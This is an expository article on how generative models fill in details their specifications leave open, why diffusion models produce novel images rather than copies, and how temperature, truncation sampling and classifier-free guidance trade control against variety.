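# Deliberately seeking outputs beyond the specification in generative machine learning

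## What a specification leaves open

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as texts, photographs, molecules or pieces of music, and produces new items of the same kind. Its users give it a specification, which may be a prompt, a label, a constraint or a scoring program. The specification describes only part of the output they want, and the model supplies the rest from regularities in its examples. Users mostly leave details out for convenience, but sometimes they do so on purpose, hoping to get something they could not have described.

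The request "a chair for a small garden" specifies the kind of object and the place, from which a sensible reader infers that the chair should take up little space and withstand some rain. It leaves open the material, colour, back height, price, and whether the chair folds, so a steel bistro chair and a teak armchair both meet the request. If the request goes to an image generator, the camera angle and background are open too.

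Given a specification *c*, the model assigns a probability p(x|c) to each possible output *x*. Engineers call this dependence on *c* conditioning, and the probabilities together form the learned distribution. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that real examples become probable. The most common approach maximizes the average of log p(x|c) over pairs such as photographs and their captions. Sampling then draws one output at random according to p(x|c). If *c* is "a chair", two draws give different chairs, and neither need be a copy of any chair in the data.

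A little algebra shows what happens to a detail that the user omits. Let *m* stand for the material. Then

p(x|c) = Σₘ p(m|c) · p(x|c,m)

where the sum runs over wood, steel, plastic and so on. Someone who writes "a chair" leaves the weights p(m|c) to the model. Someone who writes "a steel chair" keeps only the steel term. Every unstated detail therefore gets some value, and usually a typical one.

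In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave four image generators prompts that left out details such as material or colour. The tables were overwhelmingly wooden and nearly all the airplanes were passenger planes, although the models could generally produce a glass table or a military airplane on request. For one model whose training images they could inspect, the skew of attributes in its outputs correlated at 0.85 with the skew in those images. Birds were an exception, since flying birds were fairly common in the training images but plain prompts mostly produced perched ones.

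The details also settle at different moments. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the generator's internal state partway through. One of their prompts was simply "capital letter a", and the question was what colour the letter would be. At step 6 of 28, the language model could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint nearly as well as it could at step 21, while colours and textures became much easier to read later. So the garden chair probably has its place in the picture before it has its paint. (A failure to read the colour early is weaker evidence, since the information might be there in a form that the reader misses.)

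### Three senses of "beyond"

In the weakest sense, a model goes beyond the specification whenever it fills in unstated details, as all generative models constantly do. For example, a model asked for a garden chair might give it green slats even though the prompt didn't mention a color.

A bigger claim is that an output is of a kind absent from the data. Suppose the training set holds armchairs, stools, deckchairs and benches, and the model designs a seat that hangs from the garden wall on a counterweight, which fits none of the categories in the data. A third possibility is that the output is better than anything in the data, such as a folding chair of a familiar type that is lighter and stronger than every chair the model learned from. An output can have either property without the other, since the counterweighted seat may be a nuisance to use and the folding chair is not a new kind of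 seat.

These aims call for different techniques. Sampling settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the learned distribution, change how widely a model varies the unstated details. Methods that restore variety lost during training on human preferences do the same. Researchers who want new kinds of object change the training objective or the sampling procedure to favour departure from known categories. Those who want outputs better than the examples add a judgement of quality, such as a reward. Systems that pair a generative model with an automatic scorer and search for high scores aim mainly at quality, but they sometimes also find a new kind of solution.

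All of this differs from specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome.

### Novelty, diversity, value and control

Novelty is how far an output differs from a stated reference set, usually the training data, so how novel an output is depends heavily on which set is chosen. Gwern Branwen, in *Novelty Nets*, an essay on image generators, points out that the first sample is always novel when compared with earlier samples, but the same image is no longer novel the second time. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) compares written chair designs with human designs and scores them by the proportion of their words that are unique rather than shared. A chair with a seat of wet clay would score well for novelty but have low value, which is how good or useful an output is when judged separately from its novelty.

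Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another, whether or not they are novel. Twenty faithful copies of different chairs from the training set are diverse, but twenty renderings of one unheard-of chair are not. People need to know which difference to look for before they can judge diversity. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked raters which of two sets of four images was more diverse. The raters matched the intended answer 30% of the time when the question named no attribute, and 82.5% when it did. One test set contained eight chairs that were supposed to differ, but the raters counted only three or four types. The prompts had varied the chairs' material, using options such as metal, iron and aluminium that look much the same in a picture.

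Current models often produce outputs of high value but low diversity. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, designed sets of twenty working folding chairs in 3D. The chairs were of high quality, but their designs varied little.

Control is how reliably the output has the properties that the specification states. It doesn't guarantee value, since a chair can be small and weatherproof, as requested, but uncomfortable. More control also often means less diversity. When Teotia and colleagues increased a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, one model's score for producing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, while its score for variety under plain prompts fell from 0.839 to 0.802. Both shifts are modest. Conversely, a gardener who loosens the request for a chair to see more variety will eventually get benches and six-seat sofas. Control can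 fail even when the request is simple and explicit. When the prompt asked for a bed without pillows, all four models tended to include them.

### Why leave anything open

The main reason is that people often recognize a good result more easily than they can describe it in advance. A gardener might never think to ask for a chair whose back doubles as a trellis, but might quickly pick it out of a page of pictures. Gwern makes this case from his experience with image generators, where he often lacks the words for what he wants and often doesn't know what he wants to begin with. A large batch of samples that differ in as many respects as possible helps him find something he likes, which he can then refine by ordinary means.

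There is some evidence of the same pattern outside art. Deep research agents are language models that search for documents and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines two weeks of conversations between such an agent and three junior researchers, focusing on 203 cases in which the researcher rewrote a query after reading an answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information the first lacked, most often a limit on scope, such as a period or a place. These users could say more about what they wanted once they had read an answer. However, three people is a tiny sample, and the selection favours the finding, because people who rewrite a query usually have something to add.

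Choosing among samples is also a way of specifying the output, and its contribution can be roughly measured in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so picking the best of four images supplies at most log₂4 = 2 bits. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern estimates that the prompt for one of his illustrations, about eight words long, contributed under 20 bits, and that five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four contributed under 20 more. His other inputs, which included a style reference and his past image ratings, brought the total to under 65. He acknowledges that these are upper bounds based on rough assumptions, but they suggest that selection contributed about as much as the prompt.

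This bears on an objection from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Chiang says art results from making a lot of choices. By his count, a hundred-word prompt contains perhaps a hundred choices and a ten-thousand-word story needs about ten thousand, so the model has to make the rest. That count is fair for someone who keeps the first sample, but too low for someone who rejects many samples and keeps one. Still, even Gwern's laborious illustration, at under 65 bits, leaves most of the picture to the model.

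*A Generative Adversarial Network for AI-Aided Chair Design* (2020) describes a model that generated 320,000 chair images. The designers selected one, turned it into a sketch and a 3D model, and built the chair. By the arithmetic above, a choice among 320,000 equally likely images is worth about 18 bits, provided that somebody compares them all. The time needed for review limits this method. Gwern complains that 100 samples take ten times as long to look through as 10 and add little diversity in any particular respect, because ordinary sampling keeps returning to the same central region. Reviewers can also judge only what is visible in the image. A picture shows whether a chair is handsome but gives little idea whether its joints will last.

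### How models fill the gaps

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what language models do about requirements that a prompt omits. The study used 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks tested outputs from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini against both the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs, the study's threshold for a successful guess. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate of satisfaction by 22.6% on average.

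By this standard, models met 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of unstated conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A garden shop using such a model could expect tidy product descriptions without asking for them, but it would be safer to ask for warnings about frost.

The guesses were also fragile. Models' success at meeting unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as their success at meeting stated ones. When the same prompts were run on a newer version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text without being explicitly asked. The experiment is small, its prompts are synthetic, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger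 models guessed more often, so the 41.1% figure is probably too low for the systems of late 2026. It is harder to tell whether the guesses have also become less fragile.

Newer work on code finds almost the opposite problem. Richter and Papadakis (2026, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*) drew ten programs for each task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One task was to return the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and strings. The programs kept returning the largest number of any type, but the intended answer was the largest integer. In a set of short Python exercises that other researchers had deliberately made vague, incomplete or contradictory, between 23% and 55% of tasks yielded ten programs that behaved identically and were all wrong, compared with about 10% under the original wording. The rate was highest for the contradictory descriptions.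 On harder competition problems, vaguer wording barely changed the rate, which was already high.

The two results are consistent. Yang and colleagues found that the defaults changed when they changed the prompt or the model version, and Richter and Papadakis found that the samples agreed when they held both fixed. The second finding is a problem for users who want to choose among alternatives, because someone who asks ten times may get the same interpretation each time and have no way of knowing that another existed.

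Research agents behave in a related way: when a question leaves out details, they can return a properly sourced report on a somewhat different question. Wen and colleagues removed scope limits, technical terms or stated preferences from benchmark questions and gave the edited questions to three agents, one built on GPT-5.4. The reports answered the original questions markedly less well, but citation precision, which the study checked for two of the agents, did not fall significantly. The agents' search terms came less from the user's question and more from what the model had learned in training.

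Stating every requirement did not ensure that the models Yang and colleagues tested would meet them all. They followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when the prompt stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A procedure that automatically chose which requirements to state, leaving out many that the model met anyway, raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. Extra detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 programming problems that at least two models failed with the original prompt but solved when it was made vaguer or a detail was removed. No model did the reverse on these problems.

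## How a model trained to imitate produces new things

Training pushes a generative model toward its examples, so it is odd that the model ever produces anything else. For diffusion models, a short calculation shows that a model that met its training objective perfectly on a finite data set would only reproduce that data set. The new images these models produce therefore depend on training falling short of its objective, and much of the theory is about how it can fall short and still yield sensible pictures.

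### Why a perfect denoiser copies

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. A program takes a photograph and adds a little random noise to every pixel, then more, until nothing of the photograph remains. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy versions, and training adjusts it so that its output comes closer to the clean original. Each step of generation then moves the image, which begins as pure noise, a small way toward the denoiser's output. (Most systems also feed in a prompt and may strengthen its pull with a technique called guidance, but the puzzle arises without either.)

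Suppose the training set holds N images x₁, …, x_N, and noise of standard deviation σ has turned one of them into y. Training penalizes squared error, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, each weighted by its probability given y. The only possible originals are the N training images, so the ideal denoiser is

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) · xᵢ, where wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

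Here ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the noisy image and a training image, so nearby training images get more weight.

The simplest case has two training "images" of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1, and a noisy pixel at 0.2. At σ = 1 the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, and the denoiser outputs about 0.2, so the pixel barely moves. At σ = 0.3 the weight on +1 is 0.988 and the output is 0.98. As the noise falls, a slightly larger weight on one example grows to nearly 1, and each step toward that example raises its weight again. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback, and it ends with the sample matching a single training image. The paper's version also scales down the pixel values as it adds noise, which doesn't change the argument.

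### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli's answer to the puzzle is that many image networks cannot represent the ideal denoiser. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so its output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of that pixel (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys both constraints. Its formula has the same form as the one above, but sums over small patches of the training images instead of whole images. The output at each pixel is a weighted average of the patches' central pixels, with weights that come from comparing the pixel's surroundings with every training patch.

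Equivariance alone would add little, because the model could produce only shifted copies of its training images. Most of the novelty comes from locality. The feedback that would otherwise pull the whole picture toward one photograph runs separately in each region, so the top of the picture can come to match a patch from one photograph and the bottom a patch from another. With both constraints, a patch can also appear in a different position from the one it had in the data. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, every pixel in the final image equals the central pixel of whichever training patch most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

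The number of possible mosaics grows quickly. Ten training images cut into quarters give 40 pieces, assumed here to be all different. If pieces stay in their original positions but each can come from any of the ten images, independently of the others, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 mosaics, of which ten are the originals and 9,990 are new. If pieces can also change places, each position has 40 candidates and there are 40⁴ = 2,560,000 mosaics.

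Real patches overlap, however, because the neighbourhoods of adjacent pixels share most of their area. Patches must roughly agree where they overlap. Suppose the four patches lie in a row, each sharing a strip with the next, and each strip is plain light in five of the ten images and plain dark in the other five. The first patch can still come from any image, but each later patch must match the one before it, which leaves five choices. That gives 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 mosaics. If all ten images differ in every strip, only the ten originals are possible.

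Kamb and Ganguli give an even simpler example, with a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. From these two, a local model with a three-by-three-pixel window generates many patterns, in which every pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. A white band two pixels wide on a black background meets this condition, but a lone white pixel does not, because the other eight pixels in its window are black.

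### How well the theory predicts real networks

The theory predicts each individual image. Kamb and Ganguli fed the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the resulting pictures. They fitted only the patch size at each noise level. According to the abstract, the formula accounts for a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in pixel values (r² of 0.94 to 0.96) for the best network on each of four data sets: handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects, and faces. The detailed results for particular networks are sometimes a little lower, down to 0.89. The images are tiny by current standards, but I know of few neural networks whose outputs anyone can predict this closely from the data alone.

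The patch size shrinks as generation proceeds, from most of the picture to less than about five pixels near the end. Late in the process, regions more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing in the calculation fixes the total number of legs or arms on a garment. This accounts for a familiar fault in the clothing models, which produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, as the formula did from the same noise. But information does travel across the picture over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) found in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that, on handwritten digits, the statistical dependence between distant pixels grows much as a simple model of Brownian motion predicts.

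The patch theory fits less well for networks with attention layers, which many diffusion models have. These layers let every part of an image influence every other part directly, which breaks the theory's locality assumption. For one such network, on 100 small photographs, the median r² fell to about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that copies whole images. Most often the network's picture resembled the predicted mosaic but had a more coherent object and a smoother background. In other cases the object was coherent but the picture only slightly resembled the mosaic. The theory therefore only partly explains these networks, and it has no term for whatever makes the object coherent.

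Other work also supports the role of locality. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that different trained denoisers depart from the ideal one in similar ways, and that averages over training patches approximate them better than the ideal denoiser does at all but the highest noise levels. Researchers agree less about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov and colleagues trace it to the data, using a formula, restated in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), in which the statistics of the training images determine which surrounding pixels matter for each pixel, with no reference to convolution. Nearby pixels carry most of the information needed to remove noise from a photograph, so even a network that can use distant pixels might learn to rely on nearby ones. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian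 diffusion models* (2026) adds that the patch size needed for good denoising is roughly the one at which a realistically sized data set suffices, although real images also contain longer-range dependencies.

### Small changes to the network

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor data statistics is enough. They trained variants of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, and generated images from the same starting noise. The standard version, with three shrinking stages, produced fairly realistic faces that matched no training image. A version with four stages mostly reproduced training images, and one with two produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how many features the network can compute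 at each position, blurred the faces. Changing how the network treats the image's edges made it ignore where a feature belonged.

The patch theory explains some of these results well. More shrinking stages widen the network's field of view, and a network with a wide enough view can copy. Kamb and Ganguli also found that the treatment of image edges matters, because edges provide information about position. The theory explains the blurred faces less easily, since that network had the same field of view as the standard one. The patch formula describes the best possible local denoiser, and a network with too few channels may be unable to compute it.

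Levine and Weiss also derive what some very simple denoisers must generate. A linear denoiser, whose output is a weighted sum of the input pixels, always yields a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the data. Two data sets with the same mean and covariance therefore give the same outputs, however different they look. A network that compresses the image to h numbers can only generate images on an h-dimensional surface. In a test on the same 1,000 faces, fully connected networks with a middle layer of 1,000 units copied the data, while those with 500 and 100 units generated new images with progressively less detail. All of these outputs differ from the data, but most of the differences are useless to anyone who wants a face. The experiments are small and the evidence is mainly displayed samples, so they give little indication of how often a large model would fail in these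 ways.

Another, simpler reason large models rarely copy is that nobody trains them for long enough. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, cite earlier findings that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the data set. In their own runs on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs, copying began later with more data and sooner with larger networks. They consider it largely settled why large models don't memorize, and think the open question is what a model learns before copying would begin. This explanation is compatible with a role for architecture, which they deliberately held fixed.

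Marion and Wu's experiments also show that a standard score can easily miss copying. The Fréchet inception distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. It was nearly the same whether they compared the outputs with the training images or with unseen ones, even as the model went from producing new images to reproducing its training images.

A model that stops copying its training set can still produce poor images. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100,000 photographs and measured how much an output reveals about which training set produced it. Models trained on few photographs copied them. With larger sets, the outputs were new but blurred, and they became more realistic only with still more data.

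### Local rules before global ones

Models need more data to learn coherence over longer distances. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) worked out how much more they need for an artificial language. In its grammar, a starting symbol expands into a short string of symbols, and each of those expands again, for several levels, until the result is a sentence. Every symbol has *m* possible expansions. The models learned the rules for adjacent words first and the rules for whole sentences last, and the number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grew as m^(ℓ+1).

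With two symbols per expansion, three levels and *m* = 4, each starting symbol yields 4⁷ = 16,384 different eight-word sentences. Learning all the rules takes only 4⁴ = 256 examples per vocabulary symbol, up to a constant factor. A model that has learned them can therefore produce many valid sentences that were not in its data. If it has learned only the lower-level rules, it still produces new sentences, but they are consistent only over a few words at a time.

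Favero and colleagues saw the same order in real data. A diffusion model for text produced jumbled words after 100 million training tokens (words or pieces of words) and plausible phrases after a billion. After ten billion it wrote longer coherent stretches, though one sample still changed subject from a winter walk to a football match. An image model with attention produced textures first, then recognizable parts, then whole scenes. The correct number of legs on a pair of trousers is a rule about the whole garment, so one would expect a model to learn it late.

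### Tracing an output to its sources

If a new image is a mosaic of old ones, it seems we should be able to identify whose work went into it. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach, measuring influence by how similar patches of the output are to patches of the training images. A stricter test is to remove a training image, generate again from the same noise, and see whether the output changes.

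Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, ran this test at scale. Retraining a model for every omitted image would take too much computation, so they built ensembles of smaller diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their outputs. To remove an image, they switched off every model trained on it. They divided the data so that at least one of the remaining models had been trained on each of the other images. For each output, they recorded the largest change that removing any single image could cause.

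Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, this largest change shrank roughly as a power law as the data set grew. Removing all images of one person or all works by one artist showed the same pattern, although the result for artists rests on only two ensembles. In one, trained on 1,336 artworks, removing Robert Campin's paintings altered an output substantially. In the other, trained on 50,000, the training image closest to an output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, yet removing all of Jones's work barely changed the output. In a set of strictly black-and-white digits, where exact equality is possible, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical whichever training image was removed.

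Averaging many components could hide the influence of any one image, so Dai and Gifford retrained 1,282 ordinary models to check. They found the same trend, but only between 256 and 1,024 images. The trend also persisted when they removed a fixed proportion of the data each time.

None of this contradicts the patch theory. Dai and Gifford suggest that large data sets repeat the same features many times. If hundreds of photographs contain nearly the same patch of sky, removing one leaves plenty of substitutes. Their result concerns removing one image, person or artist at a time. Removing a whole style may still matter, and *GUDA* addresses that question with a method for estimating the effect of leaving out a group of training images. Very large models still occasionally produce near-identical copies, at a rate of about one in a million by the estimate Dai and Gifford cite.

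### Whether to call it creativity

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford says one way to think about these models is that they are creative, since they produce new outputs instead of copying what they receive. Kamb and Ganguli apply the word to the mixing of patches. The description partly fits, because the designer chooses filter sizes, shrinking stages and the treatment of edges, none of which specifies a face or a pair of trousers, and nobody lists the 9,990 new mosaics in advance. But shuffling a pack of cards also produces an order that nobody specified, so the novelty of the combinations is less interesting than the fact that many of them look right.

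People probably deserve some of the credit for that. Models of faces usually use three shrinking stages, presumably because engineers tried other settings and disliked the results. Levine and Weiss's distorted faces show what that choice avoids. The architecture can therefore reflect a value judgement that doesn't appear in any prompt or scoring rule. The network has no separate step for judging its results, and it makes three-legged trousers by the same process as good ones. Its training rewards closeness to the examples, whereas some other methods deliberately push outputs away from the data.

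Being untraceable is also weak evidence of creativity. An average face may not depend on any particular photograph because so many photographs contain its features. It would easily pass Dai and Gifford's test, but it would hardly be novel in any interesting sense.

The garden chair that hangs from a wall on a counterweight would be a harder test. A patch mosaic might well combine a familiar seat and a familiar wall in an arrangement that no photograph shows, but the rope, pulley and weight have to work together across the whole picture. A model that has learned rules at that scale has learned them from ordinary chairs, so the rules favour chairs that stand on four legs.

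## Sampling settings that trade control for variety

A user who wants less typical chairs can change a few sampling settings without retraining the model. The learned distribution already gives unusual designs some probability, and these settings change how often the model samples them.

### Temperature

Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

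p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(x′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x′. Suppose a model has to name a material for a garden chair.

| Material | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Steel | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Plastic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Wicker | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Doubling the temperature makes wicker more than twice as likely. But the four materials keep the same order, and their probabilities only approach 0.25 each as the temperature rises, so temperature can't make wicker more likely than wood. A low temperature favours the most common answer, which can even make a model perform better than the experts it imitates.

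Language models apply the formula to one token at a time, which can give different results from applying it to whole texts. Suppose half of a model's chair descriptions start with "steel" and always continue with "bistro chair", while the other half start with "wooden" and continue with one of ten equally likely types. At T = 2 over whole descriptions, the steel bistro chair falls from 50% of the outputs to 24%. Token by token, it stays at 50%, because the options at each step are already equally likely. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature over whole texts tends to preserve fluency better, but nobody can sample from that distribution exactly, because normalizing it would require a sum over every possible text.

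Raising the temperature produces more errors because so many wrong words are possible at each point in a text. If the one right word has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 wrong words share the remaining 0.01 equally, the combined probability of the wrong words rises to about 20% at T = 1.3 and about 91% at T = 2. The formula uses only probabilities, so a rare good word and a blunder that start out equally likely gain equally. A long answer contains hundreds of such points, and the model has to continue from whatever it has already written, including any errors.

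### Cutting off the tail

Truncation deletes the least likely tokens before each draw. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, wood and steel add up to only 0.85, so top-p also keeps plastic, which brings the total past 0.9, and drops wicker. At T = 2 the first three materials add up to only 0.88, so top-p keeps wicker too. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff at T = 1 is 0.06, which excludes wicker. Wicker is a good material for a garden chair, so truncation also discards some of the rare answers that a user might raise the temperature to find.

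Top-p and min-p differ more when the model is confident. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light". The model assigns that word a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still admits "water", "a" and "moisture", whereas min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

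La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models of modest size on grade-school word problems and ten-option exam questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. Many more of the six models' outputs ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, while the number of completed wrong answers did not rise. Training after the base stage affects how fragile a model is. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

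Truncation recovered most of this loss. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation method helped every fragile model that La Rosa tried it on, and the best method for each task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On models that had kept their accuracy, no method improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. These results suggest that truncation mainly preserves accuracy at high temperatures, which is useful only if those temperatures have some other benefit. The test used only 50 questions per task and didn't measure variety.

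In some newer sampling methods, temperature doesn't affect which tokens are kept. With one of them, *Min-k Sampling* (2026), creative writing generated at a temperature of 10 still won 52.8% of its comparisons before an AI judge. At that temperature the sampler must choose almost evenly among the surviving tokens, so the cutoff provides nearly all the control over the text. The win rate measures the judge's preference and is weak evidence of how varied the text was.

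### Whether higher temperatures bring novelty

The evidence that temperature makes language models more creative is thin. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) evaluated stories by Llama 2-Chat and found that temperature had a weak positive correlation with novelty and a negative one with coherence. In *LLM Discussion* (2024), a model had to list unusual uses for everyday objects. Higher temperatures made its answers overlap less but barely changed their creativity scores, and from 1.6 upward the model produced nonsense, including unrecognizable symbols. Both papers tested models that are now old.

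In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate novelty from randomness. They used models whose training data they could search, and defined originality as the share of short word sequences in an output that never occur in that data. They scored each output by the harmonic mean of its originality and a quality rating from an AI judge. This mean is low when either value is low, so an output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.5. As the temperature of OLMo-7B rose from 0.5 to 2, originality kept rising, but the combined score rose and then fell as quality dropped. The best temperature differed between stories, lines of poetry and practical problems.

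Changing the model did more than raising the temperature. At T = 1, the instruction-trained version of OLMo-7B scored 0.71 for originality on poetry, against 0.41 for the base version, and its quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. This compares only one pair of models, and unseen word sequences are a crude sign of originality, since a stale idea in new wording would count as original. Still, a user who can choose between them would probably gain more from the better model than from a higher temperature.

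Raising the temperature can make a model's output as diverse as human text but less plausible. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the diversity of its training text. At that setting, less of its output resembled real continuations, and a separate language model scored the output as less plausible than real text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) proposes changing the training loss when adjusting the temperature fails.

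### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral 7B scored 0.9% with plain sampling at T = 3 and 24.6% with min-p, but GPQA offers four options per question, so 24.6% is about what guessing would score. On grade-school problems, accuracy with min-p fell from 35% at T = 0.7 to 18% at T = 1.5 and to zero at T = 3.

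In the original min-p paper, people also rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity, giving 54 valid responses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the paper had left out those for plain sampling, a third of the total. In 12 separate comparisons at the settings meant to favour diversity, min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. The original analysis had pooled all settings, including one in which top-p kept so few tokens that its stories hardly varied.

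Tuning was another source of disagreement. In the original creative-writing comparison, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own sweep of grade-school problems, with nine models and 31 temperatures, and found that min-p's advantage largely disappeared when each sampler got the same number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to their table and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new data differently, because min-p beat the alternatives only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. La Rosa's results support a middle position, that min-p rescues text at high temperatures but people who sample at ordinary temperatures have little reason to expect better or more varied writing from it.

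The restored ratings contain something more relevant to anyone seeking variety. With plain sampling in the high-diversity condition, readers gave the stories 7.66 out of 10 for diversity at T = 1, 7.57 at T = 2 and 7.43 at T = 3. Tripling the temperature did not make the stories seem any more different from one another. (The quality score at T = 3 was still 6.83, which is oddly high for a setting at which another model could not solve a single grade-school problem. Three stories per condition are also very few.)

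### Guidance in image models

Image generators usually have a different setting, the guidance weight *w*, which controls how strongly the prompt pulls on the picture. By Bayes' rule, p(x|c) is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the probability that picture *x* goes with prompt *c*. Guidance exaggerates the second factor, so that the sampler aims for

p(x) · p(c|x)^w, rescaled to add up to one.

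This seems to require a separate classifier to estimate p(c|x). But p(c|x) is itself proportional to p(x|c) / p(x), and a diffusion model can supply both parts. At each step the sampler needs only the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. That direction is

∇log p(x) + w · [∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)]

For a noisy image y with noise level σ, a denoiser D gives such a direction as (D(y) − y)/σ². The sampler therefore runs the denoiser once without the prompt and once with it, and combines the two outputs:

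D_w(y) = D(y) + w · [D(y,c) − D(y)]

Classifier-free guidance combines the predictions of two denoisers, one that uses the prompt and one that doesn't. Engineers get both from one network by leaving out the prompt for some of the training examples. When the guidance weight w is 0, the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the model samples normally, and above 1 it overshoots in the direction of the prompt.

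A small example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose a model can draw three kinds of picture, which it produces equally often without a prompt, and it is then given the prompt "a garden chair".

| Picture | Match with prompt | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro chair | 0.9 | 56% | 77% | 95% |
| Hanging chair | 0.6 | 38% | 23% | 5% |
| Bench | 0.1 | 6% | 0.1% | 0% |

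A guidance weight of 3 nearly eliminates the bench, which the user didn't ask for. At 7.5 the hanging chair nearly disappears too, even though it is a real garden chair, because fewer pictures like it have that caption. Guidance favors pictures typical of their description, and unusual examples of a thing are often a little harder to recognize.

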